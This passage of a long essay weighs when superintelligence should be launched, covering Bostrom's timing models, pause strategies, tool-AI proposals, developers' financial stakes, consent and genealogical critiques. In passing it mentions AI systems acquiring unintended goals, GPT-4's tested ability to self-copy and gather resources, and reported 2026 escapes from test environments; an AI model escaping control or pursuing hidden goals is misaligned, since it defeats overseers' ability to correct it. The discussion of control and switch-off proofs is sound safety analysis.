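Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% of its current level each year, waiting saves too few people to make up for those who die in the meantime. If it falls by 90% each year, a 50% risk drops below 1% within two years, and waiting longer adds little safety. The longest waits are justified at rates between these, where safety work is worth doing but takes a long time.

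Discounting future years usually lengthens the wait, because distant centuries of life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. But it can shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would be far better as well as longer, since an impatient person also wants the better life to begin sooner. In the discounted model with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life becomes twice as good.

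### The inputs that are guesses

The answer depends largely on the starting risk and the speed of safety progress, and nobody has measured either. The 1,400-year figure is an assumption, and the discount rate is a choice about values. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and presents his models as illustrations of how the considerations conflict.

Bostrom's death rate before launch is too high, which makes short delays seem much more harmful than they are. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million people worldwide, more than three times the real number. He chose this rate because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But people mostly die old, so fewer of those now alive will die in the next ten years than a constant rate implies. With today's actual death rate in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises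 from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still far longer than eight months.

A small concern for future generations has a similar effect. A reader who rebuilt the model for the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to benefit those generations. In the same case, the wait again rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years on average, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves.

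Another reader objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, Bostrom does calculate that the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine lowered the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence. With a lower discount rate, it would grow to about 15 years. He told the reader that he had no numerical forecast, only that progress on longevity has so far been slow. The omission is important because improvements in ordinary medicine and specialized AI would reduce the need to hurry.

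### Reaching capability fast, then pausing

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers can learn far more about safety from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, and could use it to help with the safety work.

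To model this, he assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, at 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. The first two stages together take 1.3 years and cut the risk roughly in half. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause in his main scenario lasts those 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 10%. If the technology would normally take another ten years to arrive, the best plan in one version of the model is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

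One participant in the discussion called this "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the street-racing film, because it resembles a driver accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible moment. The comparison shows the plan's main weakness, which is that it works only if somebody can stop in time.

Bostrom acknowledges that a leading developer could pause only until its rivals catch up, and he estimates that any lead is now a matter of months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement between companies or governments. Häggström calculated 84 days for Anthropic's waiting policy, which is well short of 1.3 years.

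He also lists many ways a pause could do harm. It could push the work into military programs or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive when development resumes. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A critic in the discussion replied that most of these harms would come from a failed pause. That is true, but a government has to consider the chance of failure before attempting one.

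### Tools instead of replacements

Other critics would avoid choosing between dates by building a different kind of AI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people all at once. Developers could still build systems with one of these properties and, with great care, some with two. The proposal would allow AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, because it does nothing else. It would also allow a very capable general system that only answers questions.

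In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre explains what control would mean for such tools. People would make the important decisions. The makers of a system that acts on its own would have to state the probability that it does something forbidden and justify that number, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Aguirre's most ambitious suggestion, which draws on work by the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, is to prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as that a human can always switch it off. This works today for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI will make much longer proofs possible, and AI's recent success at mathematics gives that hope some support.

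Aguirre argues that medicine would lose little. Biologists and chemists already exist, he writes, and good tools would let them do far more. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar case in an interview that AI Nexus Daily reposted as *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026). She points to AI that detects cancer earlier and helps run clinical trials, and to computer models of cells and patients that might show which treatment suits a particular person.

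Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he replies that humanity can wait until superintelligence is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. Whether he is right depends on how long the wait is. About 92% of the people now alive would still be alive after ten years, but billions of them would be dead after fifty.

Bengio himself proposes a general system rather than a narrow one. His nonprofit LawZero, whose launch Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, is developing a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions and has no goals. LawZero researchers think that a system could have even unlimited understanding of the world without any preference about how the world should turn out. A biologist could ask such a system how likely a molecule is to shrink a tumor, then decide whether to run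 the experiment. The group hopes to use it to speed up science and to supervise AI agents that do have goals.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical safety case that the group published in July 2026. The safety case addresses the danger that systems trained to imitate people and achieve results may acquire goals their designers never intended. But even a predictor with no goals could be dangerous if misused. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and connecting its answers to a program that carries them out.

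### The reply from the discoveries of 2026

Promoters can answer that many of the discoveries of 2026 came from general-purpose models rather than narrow tools. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system built on general models that carries out the whole scientific process, from choosing an idea to running experiments and writing the paper. One paper the system wrote passed peer review at a conference workshop.

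A scientist has to notice something odd, change the plan and find a way around obstacles, and an AI that can do this in a laboratory can probably do it elsewhere. If so, developers cannot remove the danger without removing much of the usefulness. A commenter on *The costs of caution* was more hopeful, arguing that restricting language models would not delay medicine as long as medical AI differs from them, but admitted that a language model might one day automate medical research.

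The discoveries support the promoters' case for generality better than their case for autonomy. OpenAI's model produced most of its proofs from a single prompt, with people choosing the problems, which is close to the question-answering system Aguirre would allow. But Claude's agents found ART while working without human input. The AI systems that have come closest to helping patients, in breast screening and in the design of rentosertib, were specialized.

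It is also unclear whether Aguirre's rules would have allowed the general-purpose systems behind these discoveries. When he revised his essay in March 2025, he thought tools about as powerful as the best systems of the time were probably manageable. Models have improved so much since then that some of today's may exceed the limits he proposed.

An experiment could show how much the narrower path would slow medicine. Several teams would work on the same diseases with the same laboratory budget. Some would have specialized tools, others a general model that only answers questions, and others autonomous agents. The biology research tasks in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) could provide a quick first comparison. Counting how many of each team's drugs helped patients in phase II trials would be more informative, but it would take years.

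The experiment would not show how much safer the narrower path is. To find out, researchers would have to test whether Bengio's predictor still has no goals as it becomes more capable, and whether people can keep others from turning it into an agent. Governments would also have to stop everyone else from building the forbidden systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre calls for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation to do this.

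If AI's cures would prevent half of all deaths, and specialized tools would bring those cures five years later, about 155 million more people would die on the narrower path. That path would still be better for people now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about two percentage points.

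## Who gains, who bears the risk and who was asked

In the calculations so far, everyone faces the same danger and, if AI succeeds, gets the same extra years of life. The danger probably would be much the same for everyone, since extinction would kill us all, but the gains would be very unequal. A few thousand people own enough of the leading developers to become extremely rich from AI even if it never cures a disease. Critics could therefore object to the gamble even if AI delivered every promised benefit.

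### What the builders stood to gain in 2026

Anthropic's share sale provides the clearest figures, because the company had to disclose its founders' holdings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates from the filing that each of the seven founders owned about 1.4% of the company, or roughly 240 million shares. The $14 billion figure is based on the price private investors paid in the spring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, puts each holding at about $20 billion on the day after trading began. Each founder had also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. A one-dollar rise in the share price makes each founder about $240 million richer.

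The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. The pledge isn't legally binding, and a founder who kept it would still have about $4 billion.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees also gained a great deal. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports an estimate that they hold $232 billion between them, or about $44 million each. Early employees have much more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold over $10 million and 600 hold over $100 million. Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their stock on the first day, so most of this wealth still depends on Anthropic's share price next year.

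Outside investors own more than the founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez values Amazon's and Google's combined stakes at $316 billion and the seven founders' combined stakes at $142 billion. Some of that gain reaches ordinary savers through pension funds, though the rich own most shares.

OpenAI is still private, so less is public about who owns it. Its president, Greg Brockman, who predicted that AI could eventually make death a choice, testified in May that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. He had invested none of his own money, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, held interests worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) adds that it made about $41 million in grants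 that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held. However, it had received its 26% stake only that October (Quartz, 2026).

Sam Altman's conduct is hard to explain by greed alone. He says he owns no part of OpenAI. In September 2026 he put the company's share sale on hold, saying that safety and alignment should come first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He responded to the possibility of a drop in the share price by saying "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

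Besides money, the person whose company builds superintelligence would gain enormous influence and a place in history. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. Altman has as much glory to gain as anyone.

Some of the people with power over these companies own no shares in them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". That reduces the conflict of interest, but the public didn't choose the trustees either.

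### A developer and a customer who agree on the facts

Suppose a developer and an ordinary customer agree about everything, including the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Without superintelligence, each expects to live another 40 years. If it is built and goes well, the customer gains 5 more years. The developer gains the equivalent of 20, because he also gets wealth and fame that he values as much as 15 years of life. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

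If g is the number of years a person gains from success, Bostrom's simple model gives

threshold = g / (g + 40)

The customer should accept a risk of up to 5/45, or 11%, and the developer up to 20/60, or 33%. At a risk of 20%, going ahead lowers the customer's average from 40 years to 36 (0.8 × 45) and raises the developer's from 40 to 48 (0.8 × 60). If the risk is between 11% and 33%, a developer who goes ahead is acting against the customer's interests, although he hasn't lied to anyone or fooled himself.

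Other people would have different thresholds. In the general formula, the years a person has left replace the 40.

| Person | Years left | Years gained | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who gets none of the benefit | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary customer | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| Developer | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Old person | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Dying patient | 1 | 5 | 83% |

The old person would accept as much risk as the developer, and the dying patient would accept far more, so the conflict is not simply between developers and everyone else.

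The gap also depends on how much the public stands to gain. If success gave the customer Bostrom's 1,360 extra years and the developer 1,375, both would have a threshold of about 97%, and the developer's fortune would make little difference. His private stake matters most when everyone else gains only modestly, so people who think the promises are inflated have more reason to worry about who profits.

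Ownership has an even larger effect on the choice between building AI now and building it later. Suppose that waiting would make AI completely safe but would let a rival build it first. The customer still gets 5 extra years, from the rival's AI. The developer gets those 5 years too, but loses the other 15. If we ignore the people who die during the wait, the customer should accept no risk to get AI sooner. The developer would rather launch now at any risk below 25%, because at 25% launching gives him an expected 0.75 × 60 = 45 years, the same as waiting.

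### Asking people before risking their lives

A calculation of expected years also leaves out whether anyone agreed to the risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery, but a surgeon has to ask the patient first, even when the operation is clearly a good idea. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent".

Scientists have risked everyone's lives without asking them before. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but the test went ahead even though they had called further work "highly desirable" in their report. Häggström sees an eerie similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources,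 and also called for more research.

But the medical rule is hard to apply to a whole population. Häggström cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who has written about extending informed consent beyond medicine. If every affected person had a veto, a single objector could stop almost any large project, such as a bridge or a power station. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement without vetoes informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts the point and agrees that universal vetoes would have halted technological progress.

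Hansson proposed a different test in a 2003 paper. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Other people's cars endanger a pedestrian, for instance, but she can drive too, and trucks bring her food. In the invented example, a 5% risk of extinction would work to the customer's advantage, because it would leave her almost three years better off on average. But the developer would gain 17 years from the same risk, and the customer might reasonably ask whether that is fair. A 20% risk would leave her worse off on average.

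Häggström wants collective consent instead of individual vetoes. In his 2025 essay, he asked for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Replying to Bostrom in 2026, he asked for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". Nobody could hold such a vote today, because billions of people live in countries without free elections. Even if somebody could, a majority might vote to endanger a minority who object. Still, a law passed by elected representatives after long public debate would come much closer to consent than a company board's decision.

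### What people have told pollsters

Polls are a poor substitute for a vote, but they give some idea of what people would agree to. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent favored a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

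That spring Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or have AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organization, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development.

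The wording of the questions explains some of these large majorities. Few people will tell a pollster they oppose safety, and the 64% combines people who want superhuman AI eventually with people who never want it. Two of the polls came from organizations that campaign on the issue. But Gallup did mention a drawback of caution, slower development, and found an even larger majority in favor of it.

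None of these questions asked how much risk people would accept for a particular benefit. A better question would state both the risk and the benefit, for example a 5% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and a 95% chance that it cures most cancers. Häggström's view that most people would refuse even a 1% risk is only a guess, and respondents might be more willing to accept the risk if someone in their family had cancer.

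Britain and the United States also have only about 5% of the world's population. All three polls were taken before the escapes from test environments that developers announced in 2026, and people may have become more cautious since then.

### Developers would die too

Defenders of the developers point out that an AI that killed everyone would also kill Altman, Amodei and their families. This is a good reason to doubt that they privately expect a catastrophe and are going ahead for the money. The danger to themselves also gives them a strong motive to take safety seriously.

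But the invented example already includes the developer's death. He stands to lose the same 40 years as the customer but still accepts three times as much risk. Sharing the danger limits how much risk he will take, but his limit can be much higher than other people's. Airline pilots die in crashes along with their passengers, but governments still restrict how many hours they can fly.

In a race, the fear of dying restrains a developer even less. Suppose his rivals will create a 20% risk whatever he does, and his joining raises it to 21%. He can expect 36 years of life if he stays out (0.80 × 45) and the equivalent of 47 if he joins and wins (0.79 × 60). His rivals can make the same calculation, so they may all keep racing even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. This is close to Stuart Russell's view that the companies' leaders want to disarm but cannot do it alone.

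### Most of the value usually goes to other people

Another reply is that innovators keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

If AI followed the same pattern, the public would benefit greatly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion the day after its shares began trading. If that were 2.2% of the value its technology will create, the total would be $50 trillion, and everyone else would get about $49 trillion, or roughly $6,000 for each person alive.

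Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence against the claim that developers will take most of the gains. The complaint about unequal stakes still stands, because even a small share is a huge amount when few people divide it. A founder's $20 billion is more than three million times $6,000. That wouldn't make him three million times happier, but it could easily make him more willing to gamble than someone who expects $6,000.

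The past may also be a poor guide to AI. Nordhaus judged that an innovator's extra profits shrink by about 20% a year, mainly because competitors catch up. A company whose AI could improve itself might stay ahead for much longer. And consumers who got most of the benefit from earlier products, such as refrigerators, didn't have to accept a chance of human extinction in return.

### Nobody asked the sick

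Promoters can also use the argument about consent against their critics, because nobody has asked the patients who would die during a delay whether they agree to wait.

This reply refutes the simplest version of the consent argument, that nobody may ever impose a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it, because some people will bear a burden they didn't choose whether developers go ahead or wait. The sick also have as much right to a say as anyone else, so a global vote that ignored them would be unfair.

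AI's promised benefits don't by themselves entitle developers to go ahead without asking the people they put at risk. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue someone, and the law usually treats it as worse too. A dying patient can volunteer for an experimental drug because it endangers only her, but her doctor could not release it into the town's water supply, even if doing so gave her the best chance of a cure.

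Many patients would also care about what happens to their families. The dying patient in the table would accept a risk of up to 83% if she thought only of herself. Suppose she has two healthy children who each have 60 years left and would also gain 5 years from superintelligence. If she values their years as much as her own, the family has 121 years to lose and 15 to gain, and the highest risk she would accept falls to 11%.

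## AI utopia as religion and as ideology

Some critics ask where the promises came from, rather than about the odds or consent. Promoters describe a future without disease or poverty, and perhaps without death, which humanity will reach only if it survives a period of great danger. To some critics, this sounds like the Book of Revelation. Others trace the same hopes to the eugenicists of a century ago. Both groups make a genealogical argument, which casts doubt on a belief by pointing to its origins.

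If either group is right, intelligent people who run a risk they call enormous may do so because they believed in an AI utopia long before they had much evidence for it.

### Revelation and the singularity

The historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* begins in the ninth century, when some Christian thinkers came to see the practical arts as part of humanity's redemption. He argues that religious hopes drove invention for the next thousand years, as people tried to recover what Adam had lost in Eden and many thought the end of the world was near. In a passage quoted in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, he writes that he means this claim "literally and historically", because technology and religion developed together. His chapter on AI describes researchers who saw a mind without a body as a step toward living forever.

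Robert Geraci (2008) argues more narrowly in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books on robots and AI, above all those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil, have the same structure as early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world, longed for a heavenly one to replace it, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human brains learn slowly and then die. Geraci and Robinson describe them as looking forward to a glorious world of computation, which people will enter by leaving their mortal bodies behind.

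In today's debate, the singularity, the moment when AI starts improving itself faster than people can follow, resembles the sudden end of the present age. Sam Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains well enough to digitize them, which would be a kind of resurrection. Both promoters and doomsayers expect salvation or destruction, with little in between. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hopes for a "glorious transhumanist future" if we get AI right and expects extinction if we get it wrong.

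Apocalypses also tend to have a few people who know what is coming. In 4 Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse from about 100 AD, God tells the seer to publish 24 books and keep another 70 for the wise. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Timnit Gebru describes people in Silicon Valley who feel that only they can save the world, and calls their outlook a secular religion.

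One engineer founded a church, Way of the Future. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls it perhaps the most formal attempt to organize believers around an all-powerful AI. But one church is weak evidence about the people who run the leading AI developers.

The parallels with religion fit Moravec and Kurzweil much better than they fit what Dario Amodei told investors. His forecast about Alzheimer's disease involves better treatments, not new bodies or a new world. Such parallels are also easy to find, even in warnings about weapons that really existed. People who warned about nuclear war in the 1950s predicted a sudden catastrophe and offered disarmament as salvation, and some of them were physicists with secret knowledge.

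### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Scholars argued about the religious origins of the belief in progress long before they argued about AI. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that the modern faith in progress keeps the Christian hope that history will end in fulfillment, but without the belief in God that once supported it. The ancient Greeks mostly thought that history went in circles. Jews and Christians gave it a direction and a goal, the kingdom of God. Löwith traced this idea back from Marx and Hegel to the Bible. In his reading, Marx's workers play the part of a chosen people whose suffering redeems everyone.

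Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He noticed that "secularization" had once meant the seizure of church property, and he thought the word still carried an accusation of theft. To support that accusation, Löwith had to show that modern people took a particular idea from Christianity. Blumenberg didn't think Löwith could, because in Christian teaching God ends history from outside, whereas progress happens within history as people add one improvement to another.

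Blumenberg also traced the idea of progress to other origins. Astronomers learned things from centuries of accumulated observations that no single observer could have discovered, and seventeenth-century writers began to claim that they could surpass the ancients. The Last Judgment was an unlikely source of optimism, since many Christians had come to dread it and prayed for God to postpone it.

But Blumenberg agreed that Christianity had left its questions behind. It had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer. They had only a modest idea of progress to answer with, so they stretched it. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation" because a new idea fills a position that an old one left empty.

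If Löwith was right, AI utopianism is the latest idea derived from Christian hope. Its promoters think history is about to reach a goal, and Amodei speaks of an "age of miracles". However, AI fits Blumenberg's description of progress fairly well, because the predicted breakthrough comes from within history, through software that helps to write better software. Economists can model this feedback and argue about its size. Unlike God's plan in Revelation, the breakthrough could fail, for example if developers run out of chips. Kurzweil predicted the singularity by extrapolating from past growth in computing power, which is an ordinary way to reason about progress.

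Blumenberg's concept of reoccupation probably describes AI utopianism best. Promoters have a fairly well-supported forecast that AI will speed up research, and some of them use it to answer questions that religion used to answer, such as whether we have to die. Greg Brockman did this when he said AI could eventually make death a choice. If Blumenberg's account is right, the forecast should have the least evidence where promoters extend it furthest, and so far it does. AI has proved famous theorems, but nobody has yet found a way to slow aging in people.

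### Seven movements in one acronym

Gebru and Émile Torres made the second genealogical argument in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They wanted to know why companies were racing to build AGI, and kept finding the same people in several movements. Listing everyone's memberships became unmanageable, so they combined the movements' initials into the acronym TESCREAL.

| Movement | Central idea |
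|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism from around 1990, eager to build advanced technology as fast as possible |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself far beyond human intelligence and transform the world |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
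| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and should (a community that Yudkowsky founded) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Our effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics, or the most important |

Their argument runs as follows.

1. The seven movements share people, money and institutions, and all of them grew out of transhumanism or have close ties to it.
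2. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and their prejudices survive in the movements.
3. The movements share one vision of utopia, which they expect AGI to bring about.
4. People who hold this vision use it to excuse the harm AI does now and the building of unsafe systems.

Nick Bostrom is their best example of the overlap between the movements. Torres describes him as a transhumanist who participated in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movements are also linked to AI developers through funding. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, whom Gebru places in the bundle, invested in DeepMind, and Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, mainly Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud.

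In a working paper, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that this overlap was partly strategic. According to the paper, transhumanists embedded their ideas in effective altruism by talking about the dangers of new technologies while still advocating their creation. A strategy is harder to prove than an overlap, since people with similar interests also meet without a plan.

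The link to eugenics is transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes how Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its members wanted to improve the human stock over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, and its members hope to use genetic engineering and other technologies to improve people within a single generation.

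Transhumanism came from the first wave of eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism kept the attitudes of that first wave, and they point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ. Torres cites a paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible threats to humanity's future. He meant that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones.

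In Torres's view, accelerationists and doomers want the same utopia, in which people become digital, live forever and colonize space. Accelerationists think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, while doomers such as Yudkowsky think it probably will.

To explain how this future can be used to excuse harm, Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the part of the universe we can reach. Compared with that number, the 1.3 billion people now in poverty hardly count. Bostrom once called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Gebru applies this thinking to AI developers, saying that harms to workers are only blips from a cosmic perspective. While OpenAI was talking about utopia, workers in Kenya were filtering disturbing text out of ChatGPT's output. One said that five months of this work had left him in such a state that he lost his family.

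Gebru and Torres also argue that a system meant to do everything is unsafe, because engineers cannot design proper tests without knowing what it is for. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

The point about testing is good, but it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Researchers can test a general model for one use at a time, as they did in the Nairobi clinics, though nobody can test it in advance for every use.

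### A motive or an excuse

Torres used to hold these beliefs and worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil. In 2025 Torres told Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that the desire for profit explains part of what tech leaders do, but that AI companies were founded "almost entirely because of these utopian ideologies". *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, presents these ideologies as the root cause of the race to build AGI.

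Torres also told Midlane that longtermism offers billionaires a "superficially plausible moral excuse for what they want to do anyway", which is to ignore the poor and pursue pet projects such as colonizing space. Torres compared transhumanism to Christianity, seeing a disgust with the body in both.

The two claims about motive are in tension, because founders who started their companies out of a sincere belief in utopia were not using it to excuse something they wanted anyway. Both could be true of different people, since a founder may believe in the utopia while an investor merely finds it convenient. But the claims need different evidence. An old letter in which a founder dreams of immortality would support the claim of sincere belief and count against the claim that utopia is an excuse.

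The science journalist Adam Becker accuses tech leaders of motivated reasoning more than of lying. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he calls their whole set of beliefs an "ideology of technological salvation". In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he says they are true believers who have convinced themselves of "a happy alignment between their own interests and the interests of humanity". He says their beliefs give them "moral absolution", so they needn't worry about legal or ethical limits, or even about death.

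Becker also objects to the promises for a reason unrelated to their origins. He thinks climate change is mainly a problem of political persuasion, so a superintelligence could solve it only by taking over the world. He exaggerates, because cheaper clean energy makes persuasion easier, but people can at least check this argument. He was less convincing in April 2025, when he said that there was no science behind the claims about AI and that AGI was not coming, and nineteen months later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

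In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while also demanding heavy regulation to prevent it.

In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres imagines a neighbor who says that his chemistry experiment might help to cure cancer or might blow up the apartment building. You don't have to believe him to call the police. Torres doubts that AGI will kill everyone, but still thinks developers should prove their systems safe or stop. This is a good argument for anyone who is unsure whether the danger is real, but someone certain that the neighbor's flasks held only water would have little reason to call.

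### Believers who want to stop

Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that they share some assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI is one of the most important technologies for the future. Outsiders may need to be told this, just as a medieval peasant would need to be told that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Torres tends to treat anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all, though plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

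Like Yudkowsky, many others in or near the bundle want AI to slow down or stop. Nate Soares agrees with him. Max Tegmark, whom Gebru also criticizes, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause.

Gebru answers that the warnings and the promises come from the same set of beliefs. Elon Musk's conduct supports her, since he signed that letter and founded his own AI company the same year. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't run an AI company, and they want the race to stop even though they hope for much the same distant future as the accelerationists. Believing in the utopia therefore isn't enough to make someone excuse the risk. They must also have another reason, such as a low estimate of the danger or a large shareholding in an AI company.

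People can also fear AI without holding the ideology. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were not part of the TESCREAL bundle, and Torres remembers that its members struggled to interest them in superintelligence. Gebru sees Bengio's change of mind as something like a religious conversion, though a simpler explanation is that he changed his mind because the models got much better.

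Longtermism is a particularly poor excuse for risking extinction. It might lead someone to neglect underpaid workers in Nairobi, but longtermists consider extinction about the worst thing that could happen, and a delay matters very little to them. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 calculation favors haste only because he left out future people.

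Brennan argues that people disagree about how much to worry about AI because they disagree about the facts, and that philosophy makes little difference. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it even without counting future people, while someone who doesn't will probably worry more about climate change. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in making the world better, and writes "I'm all for religion" if that is enough to count as one.

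Torres also has a utopia. Brennan quotes passages in which Torres calls for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. Through most of history, only half of children lived to the age of 15. This is a fair challenge to Torres, but it doesn't help the developers' case, because Torres could still be right about their plan for the future even if Torres's own plan is bad.

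James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, especially of the tech elite, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore.

Transhumanism has a left-wing tradition. Two of its British forerunners, the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were Marxists. Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should make human enhancement safe and available to everyone. He and Sennesh worry that if the left condemns all such ideas, it will have nothing useful to say about new technologies. They made the argument again in July 2025, when they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" on Bungacast's *Are We Living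 in Fast Times?*

The word "conspiracy" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, who rely largely on published writings, known friendships and reported donations. A better objection is that both socialists and libertarians have been transhumanists, so transhumanism doesn't explain why a few private companies should own the most powerful AI. A socialist transhumanist could want a public laboratory to develop the same cures.

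### What an origin can show

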